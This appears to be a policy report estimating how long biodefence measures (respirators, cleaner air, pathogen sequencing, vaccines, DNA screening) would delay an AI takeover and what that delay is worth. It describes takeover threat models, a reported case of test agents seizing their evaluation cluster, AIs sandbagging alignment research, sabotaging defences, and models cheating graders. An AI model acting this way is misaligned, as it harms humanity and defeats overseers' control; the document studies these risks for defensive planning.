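# How much time biosecurity hardening buys against AI takeover, and what that time is worth

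## Why biodefence could delay an AI takeover

Biodefence protects a population from dangerous infectious agents, whether they arise in nature or are released on purpose. It includes respirators and other protective masks, equipment that filters or disinfects indoor air, monitoring that detects unfamiliar pathogens early, and the capacity to make vaccines quickly. Governments have mostly bought these things to prepare for pandemics, hostile states and terrorists. Some people who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also favour them because an AI system that tried to seize power might use a biological attack, and the defences would make the attempt harder. Only a more capable system would then have a good chance of succeeding. More capable systems take time to build, so the defences would delay the danger. The length of the delay depends heavily on how fast AI is improving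 at the time.

### Misaligned AI and the biological route

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers train modern systems rather than writing their goals directly. Training repeatedly adjusts a very large network of numbers so that the system's outputs score better on a range of tasks. It reinforces whatever behaviour earns high scores, which can differ from the behaviour developers wanted. For example, if graders cannot tell an honest report from one that only looks honest, training rewards both. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that current methods produce models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly.

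An AI takeover would mean that AI systems gained lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. None has happened. In the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computing cluster that ran their own evaluation. Christiano thinks they followed almost the same arc as a takeover attempt would, on a small scale. But the similarity is in how the agents behaved, and taking over a cluster falls far short of overpowering governments that can cut the electricity.

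Biological attack appears in takeover scenarios because people, who can fight and switch machines off, are the main obstacle to a takeover. An infectious disease harms people while leaving factories, power stations and data centres standing, and it spreads without an army. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, describes a leading American company that races a Chinese rival despite signs that its AI is misaligned. The AI and its successors gradually gain control of the economy and the armed forces. In mid-2030, with a robot workforce already in place, the AI wipes out humanity with a biological attack.

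An AI that killed the people who run its power stations before it had robots to replace them would soon stop running, so a biological weapon can only be one part of a takeover, and defences against it can only block that part. The dates in the AI 2027 scenario matter less, and its team has since stressed that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median guesses were somewhat later. Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the leading AI's powers grow enormously in the scenario while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were.

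Most public discussion of AI and biology concerns human attackers who use AI as a tool. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes an August 2026 RAND report on that threat, which set out nine measures, including controls on access to sensitive information and materials, and treated public health preparedness as both a deterrent and a response. Controls on information would probably do little against an AI that already had the knowledge. Masks and clean air would remain much more useful, because a respirator works the same way whoever releases the pathogen. Deterrence may also work against an AI, since one that expected its attack to fail and people to shut it down afterwards would have a reason not to try.

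For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera interviewed professionals with decades of laboratory experience and came away somewhat reassured: biological weapons are very difficult to make, and near-term AI may change that less than people fear. The interviews are good evidence about what small groups could do with AI help over the next few years. They are weaker evidence about a system capable enough to contemplate a takeover, which would be much stronger than the tools the interviewees had in mind. If they are right, the biological route is already hard, and extra defences would add to that difficulty.

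### Putting the delay in numbers

The capability bar is the lowest level of AI capability at which a takeover attempt would have a serious chance of success. It depends partly on the state of the world, because an AI that might succeed against an unprepared society might fail against a prepared one. Biosecurity hardening means measures that make a population harder for any attacker to harm with biological agents. If hardening works against an AI, it raises the capability bar, and the margin is the amount by which the bar rises.

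That distance needs a unit, and AI capability has no natural one. The easiest solution is to borrow from the way people describe a walk: two villages are "three hours apart", and everyone understands that a cyclist will need less. A year of progress is the capability gain that AI makes in twelve months at the pace of 2025 and 2026. The progress multiplier is how many times faster than that pace capability is rising. Time bought is the calendar time between the moment AI passes the old capability bar and the moment it passes the raised one. While the pace stays constant,

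time bought = margin ÷ progress multiplier.

Suppose hardening raises the capability an AI needs for a takeover by one year of progress at the 2025–2026 pace. If progress continues at that pace, AI takes twelve months to gain the extra capability. At four times the pace it takes three months, and at twenty times about eighteen days. This report uses these multipliers of 1, 4 and 20 as its slow, middle and fast reference cases because forecasters disagree widely about takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it.

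The delay begins when AI becomes capable enough that it could have taken over without the added defences. Installing them earlier does not lengthen the delay, provided they are ready by then. For example, a country that fitted air filters ten years before that point would not gain ten years of delay. The length of the delay therefore depends on how fast AI is improving at that point, when AI systems may be doing much of the research that produces their successors.

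*AI 2027* uses a similar term, "AI R&D progress multiplier", with a different meaning. It compares research that has AI help with research that has none, and it covers only better algorithms, which Kokotajlo and colleagues put at about half of AI progress. The rest comes from greater computing power. If the multiplier is 4 and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress runs at half of 4 plus half of 1, or 2.5 times the rate without AI help. The figure would be lower relative to the pace of 2025 and 2026, which already includes some AI help.

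### Carlsmith's sweet spot

A delay is valuable only if people can use it. The clearest account of why this delay might be unusually useful is *AI for AI safety* (2025) by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who advised the grant-maker Open Philanthropy before joining the AI company Anthropic. Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. In the first, AI systems speed up the research that makes AI more capable. In the second, people safely use AI labour to improve their ability to develop new capabilities safely, judge how risky a development is, and hold development back when necessary, which lets them safely use still more capable systems. If fast, cheap AI labour speeds up the first loop but not the second, he expects disaster, at least if the safety problem is fairly hard and nobody slows down much.

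Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is a zone of AI development in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically, if people can get them to do the work. In this zone, the systems also have no plan for disempowering humanity that would succeed with non-trivial probability, given the countermeasures in place. This second condition is close to saying that AI is below the capability bar, but "non-trivial" is a lower threshold than "serious", so his zone would end slightly before AI reaches the bar.

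The zone runs from the capability level at which AI becomes a powerful help with safety to the level at which AI could take over. Better countermeasures raise the upper level and leave the lower one where it was, so the zone widens. Carlsmith's list of ways to harden the world includes these biological measures: cheap and rapid diagnostics, disease surveillance, protective equipment, faster vaccine production, and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light for disinfecting air. He adds that AI labour can help build these, so some of the work done inside the zone could go into widening it.

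Carlsmith argues that if the world can manage only a limited amount of restraint, restraint is most useful inside this zone. Before it, AI systems cannot yet contribute much, so a pause yields mainly human work. After it, people would be working with systems that could overpower them. But he also says that early restraint may make later restraint easier, since governments and companies would have practised coordinating and built some of the mechanisms for it, and that people have good reason to distrust a plan to advance quickly and slow down only at the last moment. The zone is also uncomfortable in itself, because the countermeasures may be the only reason its systems lack the option of takeover.

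Carlsmith has three worries about whether anyone will benefit from a sweet spot, and hardening bears on each of them differently.

He worries first that no such zone may exist, because by the time AI can transform safety work, it may already be able to disempower humanity, whatever the countermeasures. The level needed for takeover might even come earlier than the level needed for the useful work. In that case, hardening could matter a great deal if the gap is small. Suppose the takeover level is half a year of progress below the useful level. Hardening that raises the takeover level by one year of progress would put it half a year above the useful level, creating a zone. If the gap were two years, the same hardening would still delay the danger but would not create a zone.

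Another worry is that AI will pass through the zone too quickly for the time to matter. Carlsmith says that this depends on the size of the zone, how fast AI progresses by default, and how far people can slow it down. Hardening changes only the size of the zone. In the fast case, where AI progresses at twenty times the 2025–26 pace, a one-year margin lasts eighteen days, and doubling the margin gives thirty-six. If people could instead slow progress to four times the 2025–26 pace, the original margin would last three months. So the case for hardening is much stronger alongside some ability to slow down, even for people who expect a generous margin.

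Finally, even if the zone is wide enough and slow enough, people may fail to get useful work out of the AI. They may be unable to tell good safety research from research that only looks good, or a misaligned system might sabotage the work. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) depicts an AI that deliberately underperforms on the small part of alignment research that might expose it and does the rest competently. Biodefence does not help with either problem, because a system that cannot take over can still produce bad work. Months of bad work may be worse than none if people trust the results.

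Above the zone lies what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people depend on it choosing not to. In his view, vulnerability varies within the spicy zone and is greater when AI has many routes to takeover, when the routes are easy, and when a few systems could succeed without much coordination. Closing off or narrowing the biological route would therefore reduce vulnerability somewhat even after AI had passed the raised bar. The time-bought formula leaves out this benefit because it treats the bar as a sharp threshold.

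A commenter on Carlsmith's essay raised a fair objection to pictures of this kind. Capability is not really a single quantity, and it is unclear whose line is meant, because developers have systems at different levels with different safeguards. The first point also applies to the capability bar, since an AI might be superb at biology and poor at politics, or the reverse, and one number hides the difference. The second point is less of a problem for biodefence than for most safety measures, because clean air in a hospital protects the people inside whichever developer's system has gone wrong, while one company's careful training protects against only that company's AI.

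### What an estimate has to settle

No published study has carried the calculation all the way from the defences to the value of the time they buy. This requires answering six questions, and each answer feeds into the next.

1. How far would the defences raise the capability bar? If an AI has another route to power that is nearly as easy as the biological one, the bar rises only as far as that other route.
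2. Will the defences be in place when AI reaches the old bar? Respirators that exist only in a procurement plan protect nobody.
3. How fast will AI capability be climbing at that point?
4. How long does the raised bar hold? Simple division is enough while the pace is steady, and a changing pace needs more care.
5. What can people do with the time? The candidates are alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend and on checking that they do, and decisions by companies and governments.
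6. How much does that reduce the chance of a takeover, and is the reduction worth what the defences cost?

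## Estimating how much harder biodefence makes a takeover

The margin is how much biosecurity hardening raises the capability an AI needs for a takeover, measured in years of AI progress. It depends on how much more capable an AI would have to be to succeed with a biological attack on a prepared population. It also depends on whether biology was the AI's easiest way to power, because an AI that can win some other way doesn't need a pathogen. Epidemiology gives some indication of how the defences affect an outbreak, but nobody has comparable figures for the other ways of taking power.

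### What each defence demands of an attacker

DNA synthesis screening acts earliest. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and many suppliers compare each order with a list of sequences from known dangerous organisms. To avoid the check, an attacker has to find a supplier that skips it, make the DNA without a supplier, or design something that works but resembles nothing on the list. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues that fixed lists will not be enough once novel organisms are fairly easy to design, which it says is well beyond the ability of today's most advanced AI. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends screening every order longer than 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), using software to detect sequences split across several orders, and requiring licences for sensitive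 laboratory equipment.

Suppliers' screening is already imperfect. Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told 80,000 Hours about an experiment in which Microsoft researchers, working only on computers, used freely available design software to alter a known toxin and got altered versions past the screening. That toxin consists of only two proteins, and disguising a virus's whole genome without breaking it would be much harder. Still, AI needs less physical help with computer design than with any other part of biology, so screening probably adds less to the margin than defences that interfere with the spread of disease.

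Ventilation, air filters and germicidal light reduce the amount of live infectious material in indoor air. They work even against an agent nobody has identified, and they protect people who don't know they are in danger. An attacker facing them needs an agent that spreads far more easily through the air, one that does not depend on air, or the means to infect a great many people directly.

Respirators filter particles whether or not the wearer knows what they are. The filter in an N95, the common American standard, stops at least 95% of the particles in its certification test, though leaks around the face let more through. But people have to decide to put a mask on, which gives an attacker an advantage if the agent can infect most of them before anyone notices.

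Early detection makes a stealthy attack harder. PCR, the usual laboratory test, copies sequences the tester already knows, so it misses a truly new agent. Sequencing can read the genetic material in a sample of air or wastewater and flag unfamiliar sequences. Vitalik Buterin argues that with enough sequencing, a weapon designed to spread quietly would struggle to reach the whole world undetected, and that monitoring would also catch an attack that combined several agents. An attacker would have to outrun the response or corrupt the monitoring system, and corrupting the system would take hacking skill more than knowledge of biology.

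Vaccines and drugs usually arrive last, because developers tailor most of them to one agent and must have that agent first. An attacker therefore has to finish before the doses arrive, or release several agents so that developers must work on all of them at once.

These defences depend on one another. Without detection, people don't know when to wear respirators, and a warning does little good if they have no respirators, clean air or drugs to protect them. The whole set can therefore achieve much more than any one measure, and Buterin's attempt to quantify the combined effect is based on this idea.

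### Buterin's transmission arithmetic

Epidemiologists measure how easily a disease spreads with R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. Precautions lower the average number of people each case infects. The outbreak grows while that average is above one and dies out if it stays below one.

Buterin suggests that better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediately telling infected people to quarantine by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the airways' immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these factors give an 18-fold reduction, so someone who would otherwise have infected 18 people would infect one. Buterin himself estimates "perhaps 10-20x" and claims that this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles.

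Measles is a good test because it is among the most contagious diseases known, with a textbook R0 of about 12 to 18. Dividing R0 by the reduction factor gives the number of new infections per case.

| Total reduction in transmission | New infections per case if R0 is 12 | New infections per case if R0 is 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 18x | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| 20x | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The claim barely holds near 18x, because at the top of the measles range each case would still cause one new case. At 10x it fails across the whole range, and measles keeps spreading.

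Defences that fail this test can still do a lot of good. In the simplest model of an epidemic, where everyone mixes evenly and nobody changes their behaviour, the share z of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz), where R is the number of new infections per case. Practically everyone catches it when R is 12, about 73% when R is 1.8, and about 31% when R is 1.2. A lower R also makes the outbreak grow much more slowly, which gives vaccine developers longer to work. But a deadly disease that reached 31% of the world would still be a catastrophe.

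If R falls below 1, each person infected at the start leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − R) cases, including their own. At an R of 0.67 that is about three, so a release that infected 1,000 people directly would end at about 3,000 cases. The attacker would therefore have to infect a large share of the victims directly instead of relying mostly on contagion.

Buterin offers the three factors behind the 18x figure as round guesses and cites no trial for any of them. Multiplying them also assumes that each measure removes the same share of whatever infections the others leave. If, for illustration, a tenth of transmission happened by touch, which cleaner air does not affect, the air measures would cut transmission by a factor of about 3.1 instead of 4, and the total would fall from 18x to just under 14x. The factor of 3 depends on a test that recognises the agent and on people staying at home when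 they test positive. Against an agent that the test missed, the total would be only 4 × 1.5 = 6x. The figures also assume that everyone has the measures, and partial adoption would lower all of them.

Against an unprotected population, an AI could hope to succeed by copying a known pathogen. If protection cut transmission by the full 18-fold, an airborne agent would need an R0 above 18, higher than the usual range for measles, and would have to be deadly as well, so the attacker would have to improve on natural pathogens. That doesn't mean the attacker would need 18 times as much capability.

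Moulange told 80,000 Hours that researchers had used Evo 2, a model trained on genomes much as a chatbot is trained on text, to write genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Many of the viruses worked in the laboratory, the most novel differed by about 7% from anything known, and they outperformed the best natural examples. These viruses are small and do not infect people, so the result shows only that evolution has not reached the limit of what is possible. The size of the margin depends on how much further AI must progress to go from copying a pathogen to designing one that nature has never matched.

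### The easiest route sets the bar

Suppose an AI could take power through biology, through hacking, or by persuading people to hand power over. The capability bar is the level at which the easiest of these becomes feasible. In symbols, if each route needs capability c, then

capability bar = min(c for biology, c for hacking, c for persuasion, and so on).

Making one route to takeover harder makes takeover as a whole harder only while that route remains the easiest. The example below uses invented numbers, in years of progress from today.

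| What people harden | Biology | Hacking | Persuasion | Capability bar | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | 3 | none |
| Biology, by 2 years | 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Hacking, by 1.5 years | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Biology and hacking | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Biodefence makes the biological route two years harder, but it makes a takeover only half a year harder because hacking then becomes the easiest route. Better computer security alone adds nothing, because the biological route is still the easiest. Doing both makes a takeover two years harder. If hacking had needed only 2.5 years of progress to begin with, even excellent biodefence would have added nothing without better computer security.

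A single route may also need several abilities, in which case the hardest one determines how hard the route is. For example, an AI that killed its human operators would need robots to keep the power stations running. If it could not manage those robots until year 5, the biological route would not be available before then, and delaying the pathogen work from year 3 to year 5 would change nothing. So biodefence makes takeover harder only if biology is the easiest route and the biological work is the hardest part of it.

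Hacking may be the easiest route to takeover in practice. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that an AI can find a software flaw, write the code to exploit it and act directly inside digital systems, whereas causing biological harm requires materials, equipment and laboratory work. But people can still switch off a machine that has been hacking them, so an AI could be superb at hacking and still be a long way from taking over by that means alone.

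It is harder to estimate how capable an AI must be to take over by persuasion, because that depends on how trusting people are. In *AI 2027*, the AI already runs the economy and the armed forces when it releases its pathogens. Humans have effectively lost control by then, so biodefence might have saved lives without preventing the takeover.

Buterin accepts much of this. He says his collective defences work only if the AI does not control physical security everywhere, cannot hack every country's defences at once, and has not shaped public opinion so thoroughly that nobody wants to resist. He is unsure whether the first condition will hold, but he is more hopeful than most people about the other two. He argues that software developers could eventually run the best bug-finding AI on their code before releasing it, and that personal AI systems could warn people of manipulation. Daniel Kokotajlo,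 who led the writing of *AI 2027*, replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that in the *AI 2027* scenario nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the personal systems would not be safe either.

Designers can at least make biodefences less vulnerable to the other routes to takeover. Hackers cannot switch off a filter that has no network connection, and people can use respirators stored in a hospital basement without anyone's permission.

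### Routes nobody has listed

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the discussion beneath Kokotajlo's post that if a misaligned superintelligence arises, the way it chooses to kill people is probably better than any specific plan people can think of. If so, showing that biology, hacking and persuasion are each harder than they look would prove little. His objection amounts to adding a column headed "something else" to the table above, with an unknown number that, for a superintelligence, could be lower than all the others.

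He also doubted that the defences would exist. Buterin's argument relies on advanced technology, and in the scenario the best AIs would develop that technology and are all allied with one another. If a defence stood in the way of a takeover, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who took part in the discussion, thought this might expose the AIs, because a company could ask human experts for their fifty best defence ideas and compare them with the AI's fifty. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be grounds for suspicion. Kokotajlo was doubtful. He said an AI could fund plenty of impressive defensive projects while quietly neglecting the few that mattered, and people would not agree on whether the gaps were sinister. He conceded that things would be different if everybody at the company distrusted the AI and wanted the defences.

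Demski's argument is strong when applied to a superintelligence, and people should not expect masks and filters to hold one back for long. The argument is much weaker for the less capable systems that come first. The capability bar concerns the first system with a serious chance of success, and if that system is only somewhat better than human experts, its options probably overlap heavily with the ones those experts can list. The sabotage argument is also weaker, because people can build filters and respirators now, before any such system exists, and check them with a particle counter. Vaccines that an AI designed in 2030 would be much harder to check.

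The possibility of an unlisted route therefore limits the margin that biodefence can add. The more biodefence raises the capability needed for a takeover, the more inventive the systems near that level are, and the more likely one of them is to find a route that nobody guarded. A margin of half a year or a year is plausible on this view, but ten years would require filters and vaccines to stop systems far more capable than the people who designed those defences.

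### What AI can do in biology now

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful experiment on AI and laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks modelled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy research as a stand-in. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading chatbots with their safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

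Only 4 of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%) finished the core sequence of tasks. The chatbot group did better on some steps, most clearly in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. Far fewer people finished than they had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It therefore rules out a very large effect from those models but not a moderate one.

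The trial measured what a beginner can do with a chatbot, which matters more for a takeover estimate than the trial's size. Much of what held the beginners back would not hold back an AI acting on its own. They had trouble getting useful answers out of the models and recognising wrong ones, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. A misaligned AI would not need to explain its knowledge to a beginner, and it could pay or deceive trained people to do the manual work. But some obstacles would remain, because the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and an AI without robots cannot do the manual work itself. The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn that the results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case.

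NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, distinguishes between AI lowering the barriers for people who lack skills and AI increasing the most harm anyone could do. Trials with novices provide evidence about the first effect. The success of a takeover attempt against a hardened population would depend mostly on the second, for which there is far less evidence.

Tests of the models themselves come a little closer. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about why particular laboratory experiments went wrong, often with a photograph. Moulange told 80,000 Hours that virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored about 22%, teams of them about 40%, and OpenAI's best model of early 2025 about 45%. Yet in the trial, models of roughly that generation barely helped beginners with laboratory work. More recently, Anthropic reported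 that Claude Mythos 5.2 accurately predicted the structures of 28 of 34 virus protein shells (Business Today, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*), but this too was work on a computer.

AI companies also set formal thresholds for dangerous biological capability. Anthropic's higher threshold, CB-2, concerns developing novel biological and chemical weapons, and in November 2026 the company judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the evidence from the company's assessment. Expert teams worked on demanding biological problems with the model's help, and no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 5.5. The model was very good at computation and literature review, but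 poor at judging which ideas were new or important.

Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company knows what result would have changed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version of the threshold in August 2026, which makes findings from different months hard to compare. SecureBio doubts that biology has a single clear threshold and expects danger to grow gradually with how much help a model gives.

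These thresholds mostly concern human misuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable has stronger safeguards against users who ask for help with biology or hacking. Those safeguards can make misuse by the public harder, but they do not remove the knowledge from the model, so they should count for little in an estimate of what a misaligned AI could do itself.

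### Giving the margin as a range

Nobody has measured how much more capable an AI would need to be to take over once biodefences are hardened. It has proved hard to measure even how much AI helps people with biology. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) attributed this to uncertain biological data, conditions that vary from place to place, and unwritten hands-on skill. Estimating the effect on a takeover is harder still, because the attacker does not exist yet and the defences are not yet in place.

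If biology is the easiest route to a takeover, biodefence makes a takeover harder by the smaller of two amounts: how much harder the defences make the biological route, and how much harder the next-easiest route was than biology before the defences. If another route was already easier than biology, biodefence makes a takeover no harder.

To estimate how much hardening raises the capability needed for the biological route, specialists could describe the least capable system that would succeed against today's population and the least capable one that would succeed against a hardened population. They could then estimate how long AI would take to get from one to the other at the pace of progress in 2025 and 2026. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines several biology tests into one score and has risen across successive generations of models, could provide only a crude measure of that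 distance, because both systems would be more capable than any that exists and because high scores on paper did not lead to success in the lab in the 2025 trial. People who know about hacking or politics should probably estimate the gap to the next route separately.

The table shows how the answers might combine. The probabilities and the years are illustrative.

| Case | Defences raise the biological route by | Next-easiest route lies above biology by | Margin | Probability |
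|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another route is already as easy | 1.5 years | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Biology is slightly easier | 1.5 years | 0.5 years | 0.5 years | 30% |
| Biology is much easier | 2 years | 3 years | 2 years | 20% |

The average is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.55 years, a little over six months. None of the three cases matches that average, so the result is better stated as a range from zero to two years of progress, with about half the probability on zero. A margin of one year falls inside that range and simplifies the arithmetic, but it is higher than the average.

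The result is most sensitive to the chance that some other route is already as easy as biology. Raising that chance from 50% to 80%, while keeping the other two cases in the same proportion, would reduce the average delay to 0.22 years, less than three months. In the case where biology is slightly easier, defences that were twice as effective would still add only half a year, because the attacker would already have switched to another route.

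## Checking whether the defences will be in place in time

Biodefences delay a takeover only if they are working by the time AI reaches the level of capability that would be enough for a takeover without them. If a respirator arrives a month later, a takeover could have succeeded during that month, even though the respirator may still save its owner's life. An AI that wanted to keep that option would have a reason to delay the delivery. For each defence, it therefore matters how long people need to develop, approve, make and install it, and how much of that work they had done by late 2026.

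### Respirators

Respirators are the closest to being ready. The essay *The four pillars*, which draws on research by Adin Richards and Damon Binder, favours elastomeric respirators, the reusable rubber-like masks with replaceable filters that many factory workers wear. They cost about $20 to $80 each, their filters last about six months in ordinary air, and they keep out more than 99% of particles when they fit properly. If two people who meet both wear one, the protection multiplies and about one particle in 10,000 gets through, but only if the masks also filter exhaled breath. Many models have a valve that lets it out unfiltered.

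*The four pillars* cites studies suggesting that 12 to 45 million Americans would have to leave home to keep power stations, water treatment and hospitals running while the rest stayed indoors, so not everyone would need a respirator. At $50 each, 40 million respirators would cost $2 billion. The essay also sets a more ambitious target of 30 million by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million. That is under $17 each, which is below the lowest price in the essay's table, so the target depends on large orders bringing the price down. Some overseas manufacturers already claim to make them for under $5 each.

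The US government bought about 2.7 million elastomeric respirators in 2023 and 2024, or 9% of the 30 million target. The essay gives a storage life of more than ten years in one place and a typical recommended life of about five years in another. If five years is right, the government will need to start replacing the respirators in 2028.

The masks also have to be stored near the workers, because a warehouse three states away is little help in meeting the essay's goal of getting masks to workers within 24 hours. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* proposes that infrastructure operators who receive federal preparedness money keep at least one reusable respirator per critical worker at the workplace.

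The slowest step may be persuading governments to act. BlueDot's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy*, a project plan for campaigners, allows two to three years to persuade one government to commit to a stockpile that would protect critical workers through a six-month pandemic. On that schedule, a campaign that began in late 2026 would succeed between late 2028 and late 2029, and the factories would start work after that. Some governments are already stockpiling. Hornbeck (2026), in *UK Health Security Agency to expand PPE stockpile*, reported that Britain would continue to build stocks of protective equipment as part of a £1 billion health protection strategy.

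### Cleaner air

Anyone can buy an air filter today, but far-UVC lamps and disinfectant vapours are much further from general use, partly because no public body is responsible for developing them. According to *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, the federal programme for advanced research and development does not cover air filtration, far-UVC, glycol vapours or new kinds of respirator, even though they could be far cheaper to deploy than drugs.

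In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed that the US health department pay for large trials of far-UVC and glycol vapours, that engineers update ASHRAE Standard 241 (which covers the control of infectious particles in buildings) to reflect the results, and that Congress give building owners incentives to install the equipment. Each step depends on the one before it. If the trials began immediately and took two years, the new standard took one year and installation took three, the work would finish in late 2032. Those durations are guesses, and the three years for installation may be the most optimistic, since fitting out half of the roughly six million commercial buildings in the United States in that time would mean about 2,700 buildings a day.

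Emergency measures could be ready sooner because people would install them only after an alarm. *The four pillars* points to triethylene glycol, which the natural gas industry uses to dry gas. As a vapour it appears to kill pathogens and to be very safe to breathe, and American factories already make enough each year to treat all the country's industrial floor space continuously, along with some of its housing. The essay also suggests a guidebook that would let ordinary people convert a building within two weeks, for example by making filters from household insulation and blowing air through them with a furnace fan. It estimates that this work would cost $5–10 million a year and produce a result by the end of 2027. Nobody has yet shown that a randomly chosen group of people could convert a building this way.

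### Early warning and vaccines

Sequencing for early detection mostly needs funding, because the machines exist and programmes already sample wastewater, travellers and hospital patients. The Institute for Progress wants the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, to spend $80 million a year on adding metagenomic sequencing, which can flag unfamiliar pathogens, to those programmes. *The four pillars* estimates that an initial version could be running by the end of 2027 for less than about $100 million a year.

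The essay proposes recognising any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world has caught it. If infections double every three days, they grow about a thousandfold in a month. Detection would therefore have to happen by the time about 0.1% of people, or roughly eight million, had been infected. A month is long enough to hand out stockpiled respirators, but not to make many new ones.

It is also far too short for a new vaccine. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and British regulators authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, almost eleven months later. It took until August 2021, about nineteen months after the genome appeared, for half of all Americans to be fully vaccinated. International health bodies have since adopted the goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a threat. Even 100 days allows 33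 doublings at the three-day rate, so against a fast pathogen a vaccine would arrive after the epidemic had peaked.

Masks and clean air slow the spread. If they stretched the doubling time from three days to twelve, the same ten doublings would take 120 days, and a 100-day vaccine would begin to arrive just before most people were infected. Giving everyone a dose would still take months.

Vaccine readiness means having factories, trained staff, supply contracts and approval procedures in place. An article in Lawfare argues that the United States needs a regularly tested national system for rapid manufacture and emergency approval. Factories without customers tend to close, and keeping them open between emergencies is expensive.

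### What governments are paying for

Most of the relevant US money passes through the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the health department. Its research arm, BARDA, pays companies to develop vaccines, drugs and tests. Project BioShield buys the finished products, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores them. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* would cut funding for all three in the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026.

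| Programme | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | $1,050 million | $654 million |
| Project BioShield | $850 million | $725 million |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $1,000 million | $938 million |

The real cuts are slightly smaller than the table shows. About $105 million of BARDA's reduction is staff costs that move to another budget line, so the real cut is around $290 million, or 28%. Some of the stockpile's reduction is also a transfer of salaries. The request also eliminates the programme that helps hospitals prepare for emergencies. The main increase is for making drug ingredients and essential medicines in the United States.

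Congress sets the budget after the president proposes one. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Bill* summary says the bill adds $105 million to develop and buy medical countermeasures such as vaccines, drugs and tests. R&D World reported that the bill raises funding for BioShield and the stockpile but cuts hospital preparedness by $237 million and ASPR's total funding by $44 million. KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026) reports that the Senate committee published its own version on 16 November 2026. The government was then running on temporary funding, which Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) said would expire on 11 December.

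Whichever version Congress passes, the sums are small beside what the agencies say they need. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) puts the need for 2025 to 2029 at $66.9 billion, and the shortfall at $33.5 billion if funding stays at the level the president proposed for 2026. Congress gave BARDA, BioShield, the pandemic influenza programme and the stockpile about $675 million more than the president proposed for 2026, but keeping that higher level through 2029 would reduce the shortfall by only about $2 billion. The estimates of need are the agencies' professional judgements, made without regard to competing priorities, so the true gap is debatable. But ASPR says that appropriations have never met all the requirements, and that products without a commercial market may disappear if the stockpile cannot afford to buy them.

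The cheapest defences would hardly affect these totals. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost about 6% of the shortfall, and a year of the CDC's sequencing programme would cost about a quarter of 1%. oliviahelens, who co-wrote the Institute for Progress's biosecurity proposals, says most of the steps are relatively cheap by national security standards and have strong support in both parties. If that is right, a better explanation for the delay than lack of money is that nobody has been responsible for equipment that is neither a drug nor a vaccine.

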